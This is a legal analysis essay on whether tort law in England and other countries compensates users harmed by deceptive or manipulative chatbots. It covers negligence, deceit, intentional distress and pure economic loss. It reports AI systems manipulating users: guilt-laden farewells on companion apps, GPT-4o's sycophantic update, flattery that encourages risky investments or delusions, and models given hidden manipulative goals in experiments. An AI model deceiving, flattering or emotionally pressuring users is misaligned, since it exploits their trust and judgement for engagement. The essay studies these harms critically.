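# Harms from deceptive or manipulative AI behaviour that tort law does not compensate

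## What tort law counts as damage

Conversational AI models, the programs behind chatbots and companion apps, can harm people through the text they produce. A user may lose savings on a venture that a chatbot praised, fall ill after months of conversation that fed a delusion, drop old friends, or drift into new political opinions without noticing. Some of these harms come from deception, which means causing a false belief by what is said or left unsaid. Some come from manipulation, which means influencing a person by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses, and which need not involve a falsehood.

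People who want compensation for such harm will often have to rely on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation, usually money. The injured person brings the case, not the police. Careless driving that breaks a pedestrian's leg is a tort, and so is libel. Tort does not depend on an agreement between the two sides, so someone who never accepted a chatbot's terms of use can still bring a claim.

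Courts compensate only *damage*, the lawyers' word for a loss of a kind that the law recognises as a basis for a claim. (*Damages*, in the plural, are the money a court awards.) Many things that make a life worse fall outside this category, and its limits vary by country. The main tort provision of the German Civil Code lists the interests it protects: life, body, health, freedom, property and other rights. Savings as such are not among them. The French code has no list. It obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to another to repair it, and leaves judges to decide what counts as damage. In England, the United States and most of Canada, judges have built up the list case by case. The Canadian *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* deals with injury to people, damage to their property and harm to "other interests protected by the current law of torts". That last category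 is the difficult one, because harm to an interest that tort law does not protect gives nobody a claim.

### The elements of negligence

Most tort claims over chatbots will be in negligence, the tort of causing damage through carelessness. According to *AI liability*, a guide to English law by the law firm A&O Shearman, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss.

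A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause another person a given kind of damage. In one of the guide's examples, a radiologist reads scans with the help of an AI tool. She owes the patient a duty of care with or without the tool. She breaches it if she falls below the standard of a reasonable body of her profession, for example by accepting a false all-clear without looking at the scan. The patient must then prove causation, which ordinarily means showing that the harm would not have happened but for her mistake. The patient must also have suffered some harm. If a colleague spots the tumour the next morning and treatment starts on time, the patient has lost nothing and has no claim, however careless the radiologist was.

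A duty of care is harder to establish further up the supply chain. The developer builds a model or application, and the deployer offers it to users under its own name, though one company may do both. The developer of a narrow tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose system on which other companies build their products, is much less likely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee.

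Courts require damage even when the defendant was clearly at fault. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos. The workers had developed pleural plaques, thickened patches on the lining of the lungs that almost never cause symptoms, and they reasonably feared that a fatal disease might follow. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected their claims because the plaques, the risk and the anxiety did not amount to damage, either separately or together. Lord Hoffmann described damage as "an abstract concept of being worse off, physically or economically". Someone who has lost touch with friends is worse off, but not obviously in either of those ways. The Scottish Parliament reversed the result by statute in 2009, so a legislature can recognise kinds of damage that courts do not.

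The UK Supreme Court has since put damage at the head of the inquiry. Two judgments of June 2021, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* and *Khan v Meadows*, give courts six questions to work through:

1. Is the harm of a kind for which anyone can sue in negligence?
2. Against which risks did the defendant have a duty to protect the claimant?
3. Did the defendant breach that duty?
4. Did the loss result from the breach?
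5. Is there a close enough link between the loss and the subject of the duty?
6. Is any part of the loss too remote, or due to some other cause, or a loss that the claimant could have avoided?

*Khan* shows why the second and fifth questions matter. A woman asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor carelessly told her that she did not. She had a son with both haemophilia and autism, and would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the gene. The court awarded her the costs of the haemophilia but not those of the autism, because the doctor's duty concerned only the haemophilia. By the same reasoning, the developer of a wellbeing chatbot might owe a duty concerning a user's mental health but none concerning shares the user bought after chatting with it.

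*Chatbots duty of care*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, applies the six questions to chatbots and identifies the second as probably the hardest. That seems right for someone who lost money on bad advice, but a claim for loneliness or altered opinions may fail at the first question.

### The kinds of loss

Bodily injury is the clearest kind of damage. A user who poisons herself by following a chatbot's diet advice has suffered it, and if she establishes liability, the court will also compensate her for pain, medical bills and lost earnings. Physical damage to property also clearly counts, such as a kitchen burning down after a chatbot gave faulty wiring instructions.

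Injury to the mind also counts as damage, but English courts, like many others, require a recognised psychiatric illness, meaning a disorder that a doctor can diagnose. Older judgments call such an illness "nervous shock" when carelessness has caused it. Fear, grief and loneliness do not normally qualify on their own in negligence, even when they are harder to live with than a minor physical injury.

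Financial loss can be consequential or purely economic. Consequential loss follows from a recognised injury, as when someone with a broken leg misses a month's pay, and courts generally compensate it along with the injury. Pure economic loss does not result from any injury to the claimant's body, mind or property. Judges have long been wary of compensating it, partly because one careless statement can cost thousands of people money, while a careless driver usually injures only a few. English courts do compensate it in cases of deceit. They also do so for negligent misstatement, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied, but only where the relationship between the parties was close enough to create a duty of care.

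Some torts, such as battery, false imprisonment and trespass to land, require no proof of loss. A claimant who has lost nothing can still win, though perhaps only a token sum. This is because these torts descend from the medieval writ of trespass, which dealt with direct interference, while negligence descends from a separate form of action in which the complaint was the damage itself. The torts that require no proof of loss do not fit chatbots well. Battery requires physical contact, which text on a screen does not involve. False imprisonment requires complete confinement, and a person who spends whole evenings with a companion app is not confined in law because they can close it. Libel, which traditionally also required no proof of loss, protects the person a false statement is about, not the reader who believes it.

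### Five users

Five invented people can serve as test cases, in England and then elsewhere.

| User | What happens | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The investor | Puts £40,000 of savings into a venture that a chatbot has praised for weeks, and loses it | Pure economic loss |
| The deluded user | Develops a delusional disorder, which a doctor diagnoses; loses £30,000 in wages and spends £10,000 on the delusion | Psychiatric illness, with financial loss that follows from it |
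| The companion user | Spends six hours a day with a chatbot and drops friends; has no diagnosis | Dependency without illness |
| The voter | Shifts political opinions under a chatbot's influence, at no financial cost | Changed beliefs |
| The sister | Falls ill from what she witnesses of the deluded user's illness | Psychiatric illness in someone who never used the chatbot |

The investor and the deluded user are each £40,000 poorer. The investor's only harm is financial. The deluded user's lost wages resulted from an illness, so they are consequential loss. The £10,000 the user spent is probably consequential loss too, though a defendant would argue that the user chose to spend it. A court could therefore compensate the user but not the investor, even though they lost the same amount.

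Dependency here means reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships or activities. The companion user fits that description but does not meet the criteria for any disorder. English lawyers call someone like the sister a secondary victim, meaning a person made ill by the death, injury or endangerment of someone else, and secondary victims have to satisfy special rules.

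### Three reasons a claim fails

The companion user and the voter have not suffered the kind of loss that negligence law counts as damage. Their claims would therefore fail even if they had complete chat logs and the company admitted carelessness.

The investor faces a different obstacle. Courts compensate lost money, but only if the defendant owed the required duty or had the required state of mind. Deceit is the tort of making a false statement knowingly or recklessly, intending another person to act on it. No one can sue a chatbot for deceit, because it is not a legal person. Young observes in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. If no human at the company knew what the chatbot was telling the investor, the claim may fail even though the investor can prove a financial loss.

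The deluded user has a diagnosed illness and can plausibly argue that the company behind a conversational product owes its users some care. The claim may still fail on causation, because the user must show that the conversations brought on the illness, and the company will argue that the illness would have developed anyway. A claim can also face several obstacles at once. The sister must show that the company owed a duty to her personally, and she must prove that the conversations caused her relative's illness before turning to her own case.

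Lawyers who write about AI do not always separate these failures, though *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, does give causation, the mental element and the identity of the defendant separate headings. The distinction matters because each failure calls for a different change in the law. Forcing companies to hand over chat logs could save the deluded user's claim but would not help the voter. Attributing a chatbot's statements to the company might help the investor but would not help the companion user.

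### Two verdicts on English law

On 1 December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI think tank, published a study based on legal analysis by the law firm AWO. The study found that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms of AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Seven months later the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the common law could deal with such harms.

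*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman 2025), by one of the Institute's researchers, describes the four scenarios the Institute worked from. In the first, a "mental wellbeing Assistant" misses the signs that a user is getting worse and never directs the user to professional help; the user becomes dependent on it and withdraws from other people. In the second, a personal assistant manages someone's purchases and investments badly. In the third, a legal advice assistant linked to a legal centre gives people on legal aid wrong answers about housing or benefits claims, and they lose income or entitlements. In the fourth, an AI companion reflects and reinforces one ideology until the user becomes more politically intolerant. Together, the scenarios cover much the same ground as the investor, the deluded user, the companion user and the voter, but none corresponds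 to the sister.

The law firm Wiggin notes that the analysis covered data protection, consumer protection, contract and human rights law as well as tort, and still found gaps in users' protection. Smakman gives several reasons. The United Kingdom has no statute on AI assistants, and the stronger existing rules apply only above a threshold. For example, an assistant sold for "wellbeing" will probably escape the rules on medical devices, which depend on an intended medical purpose. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how their personal data is processed, but not to an explanation of how the assistant behaved in their case. It is uncertain what standard of care a developer must meet, or whether failing to prevent invented legal advice falls below it. Users who trust an assistant may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Smakman also writes that the law offers no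 clear recourse for emotional harm or influence on opinion.

The Taskforce is an industry-led initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice. Its chair was Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge of England and Wales. It published its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, and Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) lists the six people who wrote it. The statement does not bind any court, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but it may well carry weight. Courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind the new statement.

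Whittaker also explains that the statement describes existing law and does not propose reforms. It covers non-deliberate harm, meaning cases in which nobody set out to injure anyone, and it leaves aside data protection, competition claims, intellectual property, the economic torts, the formation of contracts by AI and the use of AI by public authorities. Most deceptive or manipulative chatbot behaviour falls within that scope, even if the chatbot appears to deceive on purpose, because the test is whether a person intended harm. Within those limits, the Taskforce saw "no conceptual reason", as quoted in the Law Gazette, why negligence could not apply to AI failures, though it conceded that nobody seemed to have applied it to one yet. It was less sure about the developers of foundation models, about highly autonomous systems and about proof of causation where a system's workings are opaque.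 It also acknowledged a gap in product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products but in England probably does not extend to pure software.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The Institute asked whether a user in a given situation would obtain redress. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce asked "in what circumstances, and on what legal bases" the common law imposes liability for loss, in the words of its consultation page, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. A legal principle can apply to a claim that nobody can afford to bring. For example, the Taskforce expects judges to settle the uncertain standard of care from industry guidance, expert evidence and a company's record of testing, as they have for other new technologies. There is no reason to doubt that they could, but the first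 claimant to ask them to do so would bear the risk of losing.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for injured people, made a similar point in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its response to the draft. It warned that claimants may have very little evidence that an AI system caused their injury, that any firm taking such a case would run a very large risk, and that victims would therefore struggle to find a lawyer. It also asked who would be liable if a mental health chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves. The final statement added material on causation, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) found the Taskforce's position largely unchanged.

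In the legal advice scenario, the strength of a claim depends on whom the client sues. Smakman's doubts concern the developer of the assistant. But according to the Taskforce, professionals who use AI must still exercise reasonable skill and care, and can be negligent if they fail to test or check its output. A client who lost housing benefit through an unchecked answer may therefore have a respectable claim against the legal centre, but a weak one against the developer.

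SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) takes the statement to mean that victims are not left without remedies. That is defensible, at least in principle, for the investor and the deluded user, since each has suffered a loss that some tort will compensate. It is hard to see how it could be true for the companion user or the voter, because flexibility about duty, breach and causation does not add to the kinds of damage the law recognises. Judges have recognised new kinds before, such as psychiatric illness, but they declined to in *Rothwell*, even though the men were frightened and their employers had been careless.

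## Deception and manipulation without a human deceiver

Proving intent can allow a claimant to avoid negligence law's limits on recoverable damage. Someone who loses savings because of a lie does not have to show a close relationship with the speaker, whereas someone misled by carelessness does. In most American states, a victim of deliberate cruelty can recover for severe distress without a diagnosis. The investor and the companion user would be better off if they could prove intent, but their claims are difficult because a model produced the words, which may have contained nothing false.

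### Persuasion, error, deception and manipulation

Suppose the investor asks a chatbot about a small company that makes tidal turbines. The chatbot might argue for the investment, describe the company's orders and debts accurately, and mention that many such firms fail. This is ordinary persuasion, because the investor can weigh the reasons and reject them. Or the chatbot might misread the accounts and report a profit of £800,000 when the company made £80,000. The investor then holds a false belief, but this is an honest error if nothing in the chatbot's instructions or training favoured the mistake.

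The turbine company might also run the chatbot itself and instruct it not to mention the auditor's resignation. If the investor asks about risks and the chatbot gives a list that omits the resignation, that is deception, even if every item on the list is true. Finally, the chatbot might tell the investor every evening that most people lack such good instincts and that only the timid wait. This makes no checkable claim about turbines, but it is manipulation because it works on the investor's vanity and impatience. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and emotional cues that have little to do with the merits.

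Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be deliberate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case. *CogManip* (2026) also refers to a manipulator's predefined goals, and lists "excessive catering" to users among its examples. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to, and a training process could meet that description without anyone planning it. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) finds that all the definitions he compares include deception or trickery, a requirement that would exclude much flattery. A court deciding whether to award compensation would face the same disagreement.

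Companion apps provide real examples. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps, say goodbye after a short chat and collect the reply. Five of the apps answered 374 of 1,000 farewells with emotional pressure, such as guilt or the promise of a secret. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did so, which suggests that companies can avoid the behaviour. Some of the messages, such as "I exist solely for you", are false if taken literally, while others, such as "You're leaving already?", make no claim that could be false.

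The same researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told that the bot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for much of the extra chatting. The experiment shows that a message can keep people chatting without informing or pleasing them. An extra minute or so is no great harm, and the experiment cannot show what months of such messages would do.

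Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always causes "process harm", an affront to the person's reasoning, but causes "outcome harm" only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change for the worse. Negligence law compensates some outcome harms but never process harm alone, and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI also depends on significant harm. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A claimant whose chat log contains fifty manipulative messages would therefore still have to show that they had an effect.

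### The elements of deceit

Deceit requires a false statement of fact. Silence is not normally enough, but a half-truth is, so the list of risks that left out the auditor would qualify. An opinion the speaker does not hold can also qualify, because a person's state of mind is itself a fact. A broker who calls a venture brilliant while thinking it hopeless has therefore lied. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's praise, because the law does not recognise a chatbot as having opinions, and probably nobody at the company that runs it has ever considered the turbine venture.

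The speaker must also know that the statement is false, or not believe it, or not care whether it is true. The House of Lords set this standard in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. They had been careless, but they honestly believed what they said, so they were not liable.

The speaker must also intend the claimant to act on the statement, and the claimant must do so and suffer a loss. The lie need not be the only reason for the claimant's decision. A claimant who proves all this recovers all the loss the lie directly caused, even if no one could have foreseen it, and the court does not reduce the award for gullibility. The investor could therefore recover the full £40,000, but the voter would still get nothing because deceit requires damage.

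### Distress caused on purpose

American courts recognise a tort called intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under section 46 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a person is liable for extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes someone severe emotional harm. The claimant does not have to be ill, so this tort might cover the companion user. But judges keep it narrow by insisting on outrageous conduct, and a federal court in Florida dismissed such a claim in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025). The companion user may also have felt no severe distress while the chats were pleasant.

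The English counterpart began with a practical joke, which Blow (2015) recounts in *Case Comment*. Mr Downton falsely told a pub landlord's wife that her husband had broken his legs and needed someone to bring him home, and she suffered severe shock. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897) the judge held Downton liable although he had not meant to make her ill, because the law then presumed that people intended the natural consequences of their acts. Claimants have rarely succeeded with the tort since, according to *Wilkinson v Downton Revisited* (2015).

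In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), the UK Supreme Court abandoned that presumption. It allowed a pianist to publish a memoir of his childhood sexual abuse, despite fears that the book would harm his young son. Under the court's restatement of the tort, the defendant must direct words or conduct at the claimant without justification, must actually intend physical harm or severe distress, and must cause physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. According to the court's press summary, recklessness is not enough, and it is doubtful that words could give rise to liability unless they are deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive. Claims about flattery are therefore unlikely to succeed.

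Under the old presumption, a court might have found that a company intended to make fragile users ill if its chatbot was plainly likely to do so. After *Rhodes*, the claimant needs evidence that someone at the company wanted users to suffer. A judge may infer that intent from the facts, but a company that trains its chatbot to please people has the opposite aim. Canadian courts also require a provable illness, and they require flagrant or outrageous conduct. Some have presumed intent where severe distress was foreseeable, though Ontario's Court of Appeal took a stricter view in 2010.

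Section 826 of the German Civil Code is broader, making a person liable for intentionally causing damage in a way that offends good morals. It covers lost savings because it also protects interests that the main tort provision does not. A defendant who foresaw the damage as possible and accepted it meets the intent requirement. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the section to Volkswagen, which had sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. The buyer who sued recovered the price, less an allowance for use, because the court treated the unwanted purchase itself as damage.

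Section 826 still requires knowledge and intent. In 2016 the same court held that a single senior representative must have had both, so a claimant cannot combine what different employees knew. In the Volkswagen case the court made this easier to prove by expecting the company to explain what its managers had known. The companion user and the voter would gain less from the section than the investor, because German courts award money for non-financial harm only in limited cases, such as injury to health.

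### Whose state of mind counts

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in English law, because the system is not a legal person. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a tort committed by another, usually an employee, so Mishcon de Reya explain that it requires another legal person who is liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

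This leaves users worse off than the customers of a human salesman. If a salesman lies about the turbines in the course of his job, his employer must pay, even if no director knew of the lie. If the employer replaces him with a chatbot that produces the same words, no one has told a lie for which the employer can be vicariously liable. The final statement allows for non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. An organisation with such a duty would probably be liable for harm done through AI even if it had used the AI carefully. No English court has imposed such a duty on the provider of a companion app.

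The claimant must therefore connect the words to a person or company. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority settles whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. The Taskforce thinks a business may be responsible if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, implies the answers are correct, or adopts them. But someone who simply passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

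Deceit also requires that the developer or user intended the chatbot to produce the falsehood, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May's summary mentions "sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters", which suggests that a person must know roughly what the chatbot will say but need not foresee the exact words.

It is unclear how far recklessness extends, but the more sensible reading limits it to people who have at least considered the kind of statement in question and do not care whether it is true. A claimant could argue for a broader reading. Under *Derry v Peek*, a statement made without belief in its truth is fraudulent, and a company has no belief about most of what its chatbot writes, so the company would be reckless every time the chatbot made a false statement. This would treat every honest error as fraud.

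Older cases about human agents offer some help. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent gave a buyer a misleading assurance about a bungalow. The owner knew about the building's defects but not about the assurance, and the agent didn't know about the defects. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's words. The owner would have been liable if he had deliberately kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead buyers. A company whose engineers know that a model produces made-up profit figures, but whose sales team innocently markets it as an investment guide, resembles the owner in *Armstrong*. A company that removes bad news from a chatbot's source material so that customers hear only good news is closer to an owner who deliberately keeps his agent ignorant.

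In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case, Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts when a program makes the trades. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, automated trades went through at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the majority looked mainly at what its programmer had known when writing the trading software. This test works for software that follows fixed rules. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the people who train it choose which kinds of answer to reward but cannot list the sentences it will produce.

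Written instructions to manipulate make it much easier for a claimant to prove intent. In some experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. A deployer who gave such instructions to a model serving customers would have created a written record of its intention. In other experiments, they gave the model the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A deployer who gave those instructions could plausibly deny intending any falsehood that followed.

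### Training for engagement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please users by flattering and agreeing with them. The updated model also validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no specific test for it before launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days.

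Those facts might support a negligence claim, but they are poor evidence of intent because the company treated the behaviour as a fault. But eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

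Suppose the evidence against another company were much worse. Its internal tests show that flattery lengthens conversations, and its managers have read reports of users who spent their savings or became deluded after weeks of praise. Engineers offer a fix, but the managers reject it because usage would fall. The English investor would still struggle to prove deceit, because nobody meant the chatbot to say anything false about the turbines. The deluded user's claim would fail under *Rhodes*, because the managers wanted users to feel good. In the United States, the same user could argue that keeping the feature after those reports was reckless and outrageous.

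The German provision, section 826, fits best. The managers foresaw the damage and accepted it for profit, and a court could well find that this offended good morals. This would be a new use of the section, but it might allow an investor in Germany to recover savings that an investor in England could not.

Claimants can avoid part of the problem by suing over statements that people at the company made. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. In a case reported in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a woman who blames ChatGPT for defective confidentiality agreements alleges that OpenAI intentionally misrepresented the model's capabilities. People write advertisements and safety pages, and a court can examine what those people knew. But a claim in deceit requires that the user relied on the statements,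 and many users will never have read them.

### Undue influence and unconscionability

Some doctrines outside tort address manipulation directly. Undue influence, for example, lets a person undo a gift or contract that resulted from pressure or abuse of trust. English courts presume it where one party placed trust and confidence in the other and the transaction calls for an explanation, as when a patient gives a doctor a house. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that the doctrine does not depend on proof of wrongdoing. That would help chatbot users, who may be unable to identify a human with wrongful intent.

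Unconscionability concerns the exploitation of someone's special weakness. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), a solicitor bought a house for a woman he was infatuated with after she made him believe that she faced eviction and might kill herself. The High Court of Australia upheld an order that she transfer the house to him. A companion app that sells subscriptions by claiming to be lonely uses a similar method, but a court would have to accept that the user had a special weakness and that the company exploited it.

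Under these doctrines, claimants can usually recover only what passed between the two parties. The companion user might recover subscription fees but nothing for the lost friendships. The investor paid the turbine company, so there is no investment contract with the chatbot's operator to undo. If the turbine company is separate from the operator, it could normally keep the money unless it knew of the manipulation or had reason to suspect it. If the property itself is gone, courts sometimes order payment equal to what the claimant gave up, but they do not compensate illness or other losses. Australia's consumer legislation allows broader recovery because it prohibits unconscionable conduct in trade and lets people claim damages for the resulting loss.

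### Knowledge of a general tendency

A developer rarely knows which users its model will mislead, but it may know that the model misleads a certain proportion of them. Some would treat that knowledge as enough to establish intent. The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company's intentions can be found in the systems it adopts and keeps running. *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), decided by the High Court of Australia, gives this view some support. A college had removed two checks that kept unsuitable students from enrolling and running up debts. It knew the risk and wanted the revenue, and the court held that its conduct was unconscionable under the consumer legislation. If courts require a company to know of each false statement, it can escape liability for fraud by replacing its sales staff with a model.

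The objection is that this would turn intent into negligence. Every large carmaker knows some of its cars will kill people, yet nobody says it intends the deaths. The *Restatement* counts knowledge that harm is substantially certain as intent, but its commentary would limit this to harm to a particular person or a small, localised group. Liability for a mere tendency could also be enormous, because damages for deceit extend to unforeseeable losses. And a developer that carefully measured its model's faults would be more likely to be held liable than one that did not measure them.

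The objection is convincing for side effects that a company is trying to reduce, but weaker when the company keeps the tendency because it is profitable. The judges in *Rhodes* gave the example of a hostage-taker who demands money from a family. He intends their distress, even if he gives no thought to their health, because he uses it to get paid. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps guilt-inducing farewells because they work intends users to feel guilty. But guilt at closing an app is not usually severe distress, and intending to flatter the investor does not amount to intending to lie about turbines. Courts would have to relax the rules on both what the defendant must intend and what it must know before such evidence could support either English tort.

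## Financial losses from decisions a chatbot encouraged

If nobody meant to deceive the investor, a claim for the £40,000 will normally have to rest on negligence or contract. The investor lost only money, and in most countries carelessly causing purely economic loss is not a tort unless an exception applies. The main exception covers careless statements, so the outcome can depend heavily on whether the chatbot got a fact wrong or only encouraged the investor.

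### The rule against pure economic loss

The standard English illustration is a power cut in Birmingham in June 1969. Contractors digging up a road cut the cable that supplied Spartan Steel's factory, leaving it without electricity for 14 hours. A batch of steel was melting in the furnace, and staff had to pour it out before it set. The company lost £368 in spoiled metal and £400 in profit on that batch, plus £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it would otherwise have had time to melt.

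In *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972), the contractors admitted carelessness, so the Court of Appeal decided only how much they owed. By two to one, the judges allowed the £368, because the metal was the company's property, and the £400, because that profit depended on the spoiled metal, but refused the £1,767, because it did not result from damage to anything the company owned. Spartan Steel therefore recovered £768 of its £2,535 loss, although a single careless movement of a shovel caused all of it.

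The company's barrister also argued that a claimant with one good claim can add other losses to it as "parasitic" damages. Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment, disliked both the idea and the word. So if the investor's phone had overheated and stopped working during a long chat, a successful claim for the phone would not allow the investor to recover the £40,000 as well.

Lord Denning openly treated the limit as a matter of policy. He reasoned that power cuts happen to everyone and most people put up with them. Those with more at stake can buy insurance or install a standby supply. He also thought claims would be endless and hard to check, since any factory could say that an idle machine would have been running, and that it was better for a whole district to bear many small losses than for one contractor to pay the total. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented and would have allowed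 the whole sum, because the four lost batches were as direct and foreseeable a result of the carelessness as the spoiled one.

Judges in other cases tend to give two broader reasons. One is fear of indeterminate liability, which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo described in 1931 as liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The other is respect for contract. People who could lose money through someone else's carelessness can often bargain for protection, or accept the risk in return for a lower price, and a court that compensates them anyway upsets that bargain.

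### A known user with a recorded conversation

The risk of indeterminate liability is a weaker objection to a logged-in user's claim than it was to Spartan Steel's. The company that runs the chatbot knows who has an account, has a dated record of each conversation, and may know the sum at stake because the investor typed it in.

Australian judges have allowed claims for pure economic loss in comparable circumstances. In *Caltex Oil v The Dredge "Willemstad"* (1976), a dredger broke an oil pipeline that served Caltex's terminal but belonged to someone else, and the High Court let Caltex recover the extra cost of moving its oil. According to the commentary published with BGH (1977), a German cable case, the usual worry about a flood of claims does not apply where a cable or pipe serves a single customer. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court allowed claims by potato growers who lost a lucrative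 market because a company had supplied diseased seed to a neighbour. Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak, so the company could have worked out who would suffer.

The total liability could still be very large, because a model can repeat the same false figure about a popular share to a hundred thousand people in a day, whereas a cut cable affects one district. But liability can be large without being indeterminate, and the company can limit it by training the model to decline requests for share tips.

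Lord Denning's concern about unverifiable claims is weaker here, because a chat log is far better evidence than a factory manager's word about an idle machine. But the log cannot show what the investor would have done without the chatbot. Claims would also come only from users who lost money. If a chatbot praises ten thousand users' investment plans, those who profit will keep their gains, while those who lose can search their logs for encouraging words. Liability for every such word would amount to free insurance for speculation, funded by other users' subscriptions. This is a good reason to limit liability to false statements, or to chatbots that companies offer as advisers, but not to reject every claim.

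The argument from contract is weakest for consumers. Unlike Spartan Steel, which had no contract with the road contractors, the investor has one with the chatbot's operator, but the operator wrote it and the investor could only accept or refuse it. A bank that licenses a model for its staff can negotiate a warranty or a lower price. Someone using a free app can do neither, so a court would be protecting a "bargain" whose terms the operator set alone.

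William Bishop made another argument for the exclusion, an economic one, in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982). One person's financial loss is often another's gain, so society as a whole may lose little. A rival foundry may have sold the steel that Spartan could not make. If the investor overpaid for existing shares, the seller has the money. This may explain why courts worry less about such losses than about property damage, but the seller's gain does not compensate the investor.

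### The rule in other countries

American law begins from the same position. Under section 1 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020), nobody has a general duty to avoid causing economic loss unintentionally, though later sections set out exceptions. The *Restatement* also rules out most negligence claims between parties to a contract for economic loss caused in negotiating or performing it. Not all state courts follow this closely, but where they do, a user who has accepted the terms of service may have to sue under those terms, which the operator will have drafted with such claims in mind.

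Canada's leading case on pure economic loss is *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods Inc* (2020). In 2008 Maple Leaf Foods recalled ready-to-eat meats because of possible listeria contamination. Franchisees of the Mr. Sub sandwich chain, who had to use its meat, went without for weeks and sued for lost profits. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim by five to four. According to McCarthy Tétrault (2020), the decision confirms that Canadian law gives people no general right against the infliction of pure economic loss, whether negligent or intentional. Specific torts such as deceit still apply. Torys' *Recoverable losses in tort* (2021) adds that one more vote for the franchisees could have extended businesses' liability far beyond its historical limits, and that contract remains the main way to allocate economic risk.

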